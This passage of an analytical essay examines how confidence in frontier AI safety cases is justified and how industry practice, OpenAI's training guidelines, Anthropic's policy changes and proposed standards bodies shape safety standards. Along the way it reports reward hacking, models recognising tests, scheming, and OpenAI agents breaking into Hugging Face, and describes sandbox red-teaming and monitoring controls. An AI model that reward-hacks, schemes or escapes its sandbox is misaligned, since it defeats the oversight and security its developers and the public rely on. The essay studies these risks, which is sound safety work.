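Even with a long record, somebody would have to decide which process to count. Philosophers call this the generality problem. They usually discuss it for perception and memory, but it applies to safety cases too. A particular case for a language model is an example of writing a safety case, of writing one for an AI system, of writing an inability argument based on fine-tuned tests, and of what one team did in one month. The broadest description brings in thousands of cases for nuclear plants and railways,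 most of which are irrelevant. The narrowest covers a single event, whose success rate can only be 0% or 100%. Reliabilism by itself does not determine which description is correct, and a developer would prefer the one with the best record. "Reading and understanding the test results" is also too narrow, because a reviewer may read the results perfectly and still be misled by a poor choice of tests.

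In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a test that does not require a record. They consider belief in a safety case justified when it is "indefeasible", meaning that people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them. Reviewers could apply this test to a single safety case today, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts "that we do not know about". That condition is hard to meet for frontier models, because users may find new abilities after release. A reviewer who claims that no important doubt is missing needs a reason to think that the search for doubts is reliable.

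### Whether the value judgements are finished

Kaas and Habli hold that when someone makes a safety claim, "the normative work has already been done". In their view, people made the value judgements when they set the safety threshold, and the only question left is whether the system meets it.

Suppose the hospital decides that at most 2% of the patients the ventilator system calls ready may not be. In a trial, the system calls 500 patients ready and is wrong about 5 of them, or 1%. If the true rate were exactly 2%, a trial of this size would still produce five or fewer errors about one time in fifteen. One reviewer considers that chance small enough and says that the system meets the limit. Another wants it to be less than one in twenty and asks for a larger trial. Both accept the limit, the data and the arithmetic, but they disagree about how bad it would be to approve a system that doesn't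 meet the limit, compared with leaving some patients on ventilators longer than necessary while the trial continues.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended it to choices that scientists make earlier in their work, such as how to classify an ambiguous result. Developers face the same choices when they build a safety case for an AI system. If a red team gets a model to complete most of an attack and then does the rest by hand, somebody has to decide whether to record the attempt as a success.

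Kaas and Habli concede in a footnote that values can influence how people interpret evidence, and that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets a threshold. But they maintain that fact and value can still be separated conceptually. That may be true, but a reviewer has to give a single verdict that depends on both.

One remedy is to decide in advance how confident reviewers must be, as well as how much risk is acceptable. The question about the ventilator trial has one answer once both figures are fixed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the confidence needed depends on the claim and the decision, and they cite existing engineering standards that grade systems by how much assurance they require. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that such standards specify how much rigour car and aircraft makers need for a given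 level of risk. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so its developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

The remedy also works only for doubts that can be expressed as numbers. A reviewer has no sample from which to calculate whether a red team was inventive enough to anticipate real attackers. The reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and in doing so takes a view on what risk other people should bear.

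### How doubts add up

The writer of a safety case might try to avoid this judgement by reporting how confident the reader should be and leaving the decision to someone else. That requires a confidence figure for the whole argument, which is usually much lower than the figures for its parts.

Suppose an argument needs four claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that learning about one tells the reviewer nothing about the others, the chance that all four are true is 0.95 multiplied by itself four times, or about 81%. With ten such claims it is about 60%. If the claims are dependent, the answer changes, but only within limits:

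| Claims needed, each held at 95% | Doubts never coincide | Claims independent | Doubts always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

In the cyberattack example, a developer claims that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will keep failing the tasks after release. Both claims might be false for the same reason, such as the developer's poor choice of fine-tuning data. When doubts overlap like this, confidence in the whole argument is higher than the product of the confidence in each claim, though it can't exceed confidence in the weakest one.

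Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a cautious rule for cases where multiplication may not be appropriate, which is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. This rule produces the first column of figures. Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions, but the result is a lower limit whether or not the claims are independent.

Dependence has the opposite effect when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose a developer uses two sets of tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If both rely on the same way of prompting the model, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be close to 10%. Barrett and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when the first did not already make the second likely. A developer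 may therefore learn little more from ten similar tests than from one.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried these rules on a safety case for frontier AI. They took the published cyber template that Feakins and colleagues later criticised and wrote out a possible argument for its claim about novel attacks. One fragment contains the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That includes one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each stage has its own evidence and an assumption that the evidence is sound or representative. With a further assumption that no time is lost between stages, there are seven components.

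Multiplying made-up confidence levels of between 60% and 90% for the components gives about 17% confidence in the fragment. Adding up the doubts instead leaves zero confidence. To reach 95% for the fragment, every component needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that sure about matters such as whether executives would shut down a product within a day, at great cost to the company. They also warn that even 95% might be too low for a high-risk system, and a full safety case has many more components than the fragment.

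Some of this pessimism comes from the method. Every new claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a developer that writes down an awkward assumption gets a worse score than a rival that leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues consider these adjustments ad hoc and subjective. A regulator that compared totals from different companies would risk rewarding those that state fewer of their assumptions.

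Another weakness is that somebody has to supply the initial figures. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with a panel of fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They gave the copies roles such as economist or futurist, asked each for a probability, showed them the group's answers and asked again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, they found the panel better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. They then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters in the cyber case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of holding up, and repeated runs produced similar figures.

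Repeatable estimates are useful but not necessarily accurate. Fifty copies of one model probably share many of its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent experts. A good score on public forecasting questions is only a rough guide to how well the panel judges safety arguments, because most of the doubts about the cyber case have no set date when the answer will be known.

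*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes more elaborate methods, such as Bayesian networks, which model how claims influence one another, and Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from uncertainty. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a reviewer who has seen conflicting evidence give a different answer from one who has seen none. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that when two NASA researchers altered the worked examples in twelve proposals for quantifying confidence, every method could produce implausible results. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for the 2024 study, Barrett and colleagues count 13 with a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one with a positive opinion. Diemert and Weber (2026) note in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that the work involved also discourages people from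 using these methods.

Bloomfield and Rushby think their approach avoids the worst of these problems because they check the logic of a case before assigning any numbers. But Barrett and colleagues report that the two attach little significance to the final figure and recommend using it only for comparisons. In the seven-day fragment, answering the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about shutting down would raise it only to 20%. Nobody should believe the 17% itself, but a team with limited time might reasonably start with detection.

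People can easily confuse confidence in an argument with a probability stated within it. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the reliability of a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun all day, and past results may show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. For a severe risk, doubt about the argument can greatly raise the overall probability. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.1%. A reviewer is 95% confident that the argument is correct, and if it is wrong, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. The reviewer should then put the overall chance at up to about 0.6%, six times the developer's figure. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering the developer's figure to 0.01% would make little difference. The forecaster can calculate the 95% from past results, but the reviewer of an AI safety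 case has to estimate it.

### The author's bias

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is probably the method's best-known critic, according to Hawkins. One of the problems she identifies is confirmation bias, in which people whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. A team writing a safety case for the ventilator system might count the patients the system took off ventilation too early but not those it kept on too long. Barrett and colleagues give an example from AI, in which a developer tests for hacking ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it.

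Bloomfield and Rushby say that good evidence must distinguish between a claim and its opposite, and the same test applies to a whole safety case. If a team would have written an equally favourable case for a dangerous model, a reviewer learns very little from the fact that it wrote one. Such bias would undermine the reliability that Kaas and Habli require.

Leveson has also suggested that confirmation bias spreads to regulators. According to Andrew Rae's summary of her view in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence and stops acting as their adversary. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an unbiased safety case. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms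 of safety cases, such as the claim that people only write them at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Some engineers are less worried. Replying to Rae, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs without safety cases don't suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to the same list, reports no systematic difference between assessors under the two systems and adds that some companies submit the same arguments to both. These are personal impressions, but anyone who assesses a product mainly from its maker's evidence is exposed to the maker's bias, with or without a safety case. Safety cases do give the maker more choice about which evidence to include, whereas a list of required tests stops a company from leaving out an inconvenient one.

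Leveson's paper also attracted attention for claiming that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any system of regulation.

The usual answer to the charge of bias is to have other people argue the opposite side. Hawkins says that a good safety case must also ask why the system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want teams to search for defeaters throughout development and record them in the case, along with the response to each. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for the conclusion they want, much as a defence lawyer does, and recommend appointing challengers, some from outside the company, to find flaws. They cite a missile defence system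 in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

The comparison with a court is helpful, but it also shows what the review of a safety case might lack. A prosecutor has investigators and can compel witnesses to give evidence, and someone other than the two lawyers decides the case. An outside challenger may get a few weeks with a model and see only the records the company chooses to share. When one side has so much more time and information, there is no reason to expect the two sides' opposite biases to cancel out. The challenger has the advantage of needing only one serious flaw to defeat the case, but finding it may take access that only the company can give.

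Answering challenges to a safety case can also raise confidence more than it should. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should only restore people's earlier confidence or raise it further. If every answered doubt added to confidence, a developer could improve its case by listing easy objections and refuting them. A long record of answered doubts justifies more confidence when the people who raised them were free to choose hard ones.

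## How developers' practice becomes a standard

Frontier AI has no standards of rigour like those that car and aircraft makers follow, so anyone judging whether a developer has done enough will probably start by comparing it with other developers. This is easier than it was in 2023 because companies have since published much more about what they do.

Governments encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government did so ahead of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, partly so that developers could share practices. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish theirs. Four more joined later, but only twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR.

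### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Safety cases may now be following the same path. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

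As The Indian Express points out, the guidelines cover only training, not a model's use inside the company or its release to the public. They still partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases start when the model is already finished.

The technical part begins with alignment training, which should keep the model from learning bad habits. A "reward hack" occurs when a model gets a high score in an unintended way, such as by finding the answer key instead of solving the problem, and each success reinforces the behaviour. OpenAI suggests that AI agents and people check the training data for faulty tasks, and that developers adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. They should not show automated graders a model's chain of thought,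 the reasoning it writes out as it works, because the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people monitoring that reasoning would learn less from it.

Containment means keeping the model inside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it trains. OpenAI wants developers to have versions of the model from partway through training attack the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, and to close any gaps the attacks reveal. Developers should also store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

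OpenAI asks for a live monitoring system with high recall, meaning it catches most of the misbehaviour it looks for, even if it also raises some false alarms. A priority alert goes to an on-call staff member, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time.

The guidelines also assign responsibilities within the company. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a "dissent report", in which another member of staff looks for holes in the safety case and separately assesses the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the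 company should start its plan for pausing every affected run.

Leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and the technology site IT之家 reports that this should count in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, since the model may have generated or graded data for other models. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find the cause, such as removing one element of the training and checking whether the behaviour persists. The company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

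The writer of the dissent report has a role like that of the challengers Barrett and colleagues recommended, but works for the company. The people with vetoes are also insiders, all of them executives. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. He considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would be enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. By Buhl and colleagues' definition, a safety case would also need an argument that the measures keep the risk acceptable.

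OpenAI says that these best practices "reflect our current learnings" and that it expects them to change. Those learnings come from one company's work, but OpenAI's opening demand covers any developer's frontier training runs. The document therefore describes what OpenAI does, or is trying to do, and also proposes what every developer should do.

### From aspiration to internal rule

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them. Six weeks later it announced Control Room, a system that tracks research jobs across its computers and can stop them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case.

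Control Room gives each job an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. If a monitoring system detects a problem, it can have the permission withdrawn, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers change their own code too often for critical protections to be safe there.

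On 18 November OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slowed its releases. A model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before outsiders can use it. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

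OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, a rule it adopted after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Once employees start using a model, they may connect it to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding system and real-time monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

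In September, OpenAI reserved the term "safety case" for an ideal that its documentation might one day reach. By November, it used the term for documents that its researchers already needed before they could run a job. The documents may have become more rigorous in those weeks, but the change of name doesn't show that they did. A list of companies with safety cases for training would now include OpenAI, whatever the documents contain.

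### Standards shared between companies

OpenAI's internal rules do not bind its competitors, and the largest companies have been looking for a way to share standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They had in mind something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

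Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* recounts that they had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. FINRA is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the plan as reported would copy FINRA's way of writing rules without that supervision.

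The companies' tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, its rules would cover pre-release tests, how companies report incidents, and the certification of independent auditors. At the time of the reports, nobody had explained what the body could do to a company that ignored its rules.

A new authority would need to decide quickly what counts as an adequate test, and the tests its founders already run would be an obvious place to start. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Who writes the rules could affect their content as well as the balance of power. Cohere's safety framework covers insecure code and illegal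 discrimination, among other harms, while the three founders' frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and automated AI research. Standards based on the founders' practice would probably omit some of what Cohere tests for.

OpenAI has also asked the United States to lead work on international standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards. This is close to what reviewers of safety cases now lack. The standards could cover how to measure capabilities, how people should oversee automated research, and how to grade the severity of incidents. But OpenAI said they would not automatically bring licences, approval requirements or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV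 Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Governments could therefore agree on what counts as good evidence without requiring any company to present it.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capability itself in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how monitoring must improve before each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

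OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one, given what came before. If the passage has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

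A model that gives every token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site relaying a TechCrunch report. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage an overall probability of one in 10,000, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into two longer ones. The first model has a perplexity of 10 and the second has a perplexity of 100, although they predict the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

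Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses some improvements, such as those from reasoning step by step. Two models with the same perplexity might therefore differ considerably in what they can do. OpenAI published the record of its models' perplexity to help establish a shared measure, but the figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It chose this because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It does not specify a perplexity figure for the threshold, the level of monitorability a developer would have to reach, who would enforce the limits, or what governments would do. It says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

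OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed training without a common rule for when to do so. In a post, OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and gives its September pause in training as a costly example. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it described as independent of any safety incident. Infocom reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development hours before OpenAI's post.

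### How the law refers to practice

California and the European Union already have legal texts that build on the companies' frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. In a passage that METR reproduces, the act requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds, but once it publishes the framework, it must by law follow it. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

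The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar structure. Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk, the code's term for the most serious dangers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The code thus sets the form of the tiers but leaves much of their content to the company. It uses the "state of the art" as its measure of quality, for example for signatories' safety frameworks.

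"Industry consensus" and "state of the art" can mean different things. An industry consensus is whatever most companies agree on, so it changes when they change their minds. The state of the art normally means the best methods available, even if only one company or university group uses them. But someone has to find out which methods are best, and much of the relevant work on frontier AI takes place inside the companies.

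OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves both as the framework that California requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU code requires. When OpenAI announced it, the company said that the new framework applied relevant parts of the older Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. The document credits METR's original proposal, "industry best practices" and international standards for managing AI risk as sources.

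To meet the requirement for thresholds, OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help.

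These definitions repeat, almost word for word, the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework that METR quotes. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI introduced those two levels in April 2025, in a revision that also let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When California's act became law in September 2025, OpenAI had already written the thresholds that it now has a legal duty to follow.

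The framework is less definite about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it allows for "appropriate safety margins", but the section on accepting risk gives no figure for either. To handle uncertain evidence, OpenAI treats what a model achieves in one round of testing as a lower limit on its capability, because users may find better prompts or tools. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence.

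OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Such a record could serve as a safety case if it set out the whole argument as well as the conclusion.

Documents like this can also help form the consensus that the law mentions. OpenAI cites industry best practice as a source for its framework, and a regulator trying to find out what that practice is would naturally read the framework.

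### How uniform the practice is

METR's comparison of the twelve safety policies, in its edition of December 2025, gives some idea of how much there is to agree on:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
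| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Bringing out a model's full capability in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, accountability and updates, but any careful company might promise those. Agreement is weakest on testing a model in a way that does not underestimate its abilities, and five of the twelve policies contain no such commitment. Yet the whole argument in the cyberattack example depended on the claim that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has. The counts cover only what the policies state, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires. Anthropic has replaced its policy since METR made the comparison.

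Policies that share an element can still differ in its content. Every policy except that of the Korean company Naver covers cyberattacks in some form, and every policy except Cohere's covers chemical or biological weapons. Only about half cover AI systems that automate AI research. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on test scores.

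Developers' thresholds for biological weapons can differ widely. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a new model gives novices serious help with a known pathogen, but several models already on the market give the same help. The new model would cross OpenAI's High threshold, but Meta could argue that it does not uniquely enable an attack. Anthropic's threshold, in the version METR compared, was significant help to people with a basic technical background. Microsoft rated such help as high risk if it went to a medium-skilled person and critical if it went to a low-skilled person.

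Safety cases appear to be less common than most of the elements METR counted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI consults when it assesses risk, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured documentation inspired by safety cases in other industries. An official looking for industry-consensus best practice on safety cases would find a few companies' policies and OpenAI's guidelines for training, which OpenAI expects to revise.

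## Whether practice can justify a standard

Suppose every frontier developer fine-tuned its models to bring out hidden abilities, ran the same cyberattack tests and released any model that failed them. An official looking for a consensus would then have found one, and might reason as follows:

1. Frontier developers test their models in this way before release.
2. Therefore, a developer that tests its model in this way has done enough.

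The fact that developers commonly run certain tests doesn't establish that those tests are adequate. The tests might miss the attacks that matter, or the developers might know that the tests are weak and run them because they are cheap. Philosophers usually trace the general point to David Hume, who complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Here, part of the missing step is factual. Counting the companies that run a test cannot show whether the test would catch a dangerous model, or whether the public should accept the remaining risk.

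Anyone who wants to rescue the argument needs a further premise, one that connects what developers do with what is good enough.

### Expert knowledge

One possible reason to let practice set the standard is that developers know best. Engineers who have worked with a model for months know things that no manual contains. They may recognise that a low score on hacking tasks comes from a broken tool rather than a lack of ability, or that the model stops early on long tasks unless someone prompts it in a particular way. An outsider writing rules from published papers would miss this. If such engineers settle on a method, their choice is some evidence that the method is good.

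The strength of this evidence depends on why the companies adopted the same practice. Agreement among twelve companies would be strong evidence if each had reached the same conclusion independently, but the companies read one another's policies, and OpenAI lists industry best practices among the sources of its own framework. Companies also consider cost and launch dates when choosing tests, so their practice is an imperfect guide to what their experts believe.

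The standard is also supposed to judge developers' own conduct, and developers are open to the same confirmation bias as people who write safety cases. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in decisions about dangerous systems, and doubts that even people who have worked hard to make a system safe can think critically about its risks.

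Reviewers in any technical field depend on insiders, because few other people have the expertise. A sensible reviewer would discount what developers say in their own favour and give more weight to what they say against their own interest. Developers have been frank about the limits of their methods. Google DeepMind called its first safety framework, published in 2024, exploratory. OpenAI described its early risk thresholds as speculative, and Anthropic called its commitments a current best guess. Anyone who relies on the developers' expertise has to accept these statements too. A reviewer therefore has good reason to use the developers' tests, but not to treat them as sufficient.

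### Feasibility

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, defends current practice on different grounds. He accepts that it is crude but argues that nothing better is available yet. American nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they deal with a limited set of accidents that might damage a reactor core. To quantify the risk of AI helping someone make biological weapons, a developer would need to know which steps of production a model could help with, whom it could help, and by how much. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no such models to study and no incidents to count. He thought a mature understanding could easily take decades.

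Karnofsky therefore wants companies to manage risk the way they develop products, by putting out a rough version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. He compares the early frameworks to a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is worth trying out. In his view, the alternative to them is to do very little until the science improves. He thinks critics should worry less about the frameworks' lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the open questions they list. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

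This is a persuasive reason to start with imperfect safeguards, but it doesn't make them adequate. Revision also depends on feedback, which is much slower for catastrophic risks than for products. The feedback is lopsided because customers complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, while a person who gets a harmful answer has good reason not to report it. A company that only responds to feedback could therefore end up with weaker filters.

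By 2026 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the company's policy with making its models more resistant to jailbreaks in a few dangerous areas than they would otherwise have been. Many departments had to cooperate on this, and the policy gave them a common goal that looked achievable.

The policy's higher levels had the opposite effect. They implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency disappeared, and he felt that the company's risk assessment was under "distortive pressure". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*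 explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

That is good evidence that an unreachable requirement can corrupt the measurements it relies on. Anthropic's response also illustrates the problem with basing a standard on practice. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped many of its earlier commitments. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these included a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's main reason was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

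Competition may be a good reason for Anthropic to change its own conduct, but it is not evidence that the old safeguards were unnecessary. An official who took the standard from developers' practice would still have had to lower it that month, although the models were no less dangerous than before. Anthropic seems to recognise the difference between its own conduct and a standard for the industry, since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate section of recommendations for safety across the industry.

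### When nobody can meet the standard

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made the most detailed forecast of how far developers will fall short. He considered safety cases for AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Such a case would have to show that the company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, was below roughly 0.25%. If companies build these systems within four years, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of making cases that strong.

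One obstacle is that the company would have to keep its models safe from the world's most capable state hackers. Another is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. Greenblatt guessed that even if all the evidence about scheming came out favourably, which he thought perhaps 15% likely, he would still put the chance of scheming at around 3%. To get down to 0.25%, the company would need another argument that reduced the risk by a factor of twelve. These are one person's estimates, but the difficulty doesn't depend on their being exact.

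A release standard that no model meets still gives clear guidance, even if companies dislike it, and is not necessarily too high. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The standard is consistent with this principle because a developer that cannot show its model to be safe can decline to release it.

The better reply is that declining might do more harm than good. Greenblatt himself thinks that a notably responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its powerful models to reduce the risk from less careful competitors. If he is right, the company is justified in going ahead, but not in calling the model acceptably safe. Similarly, a surgeon in a field hospital may be right to operate with unsterilised instruments if the patient will otherwise die, but that is no reason to change the standard for sterile instruments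 so that those ones meet it.

Under METR's original proposal for safety frameworks, a company that continued scaling because its competitors would not stop was supposed to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was making an exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked on the proposal, would now tone down that statement, because a company may be unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

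In that situation nobody knows, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, as Buhl and colleagues propose, the developer has not met the standard, whatever reasons it may have for releasing the model anyway.

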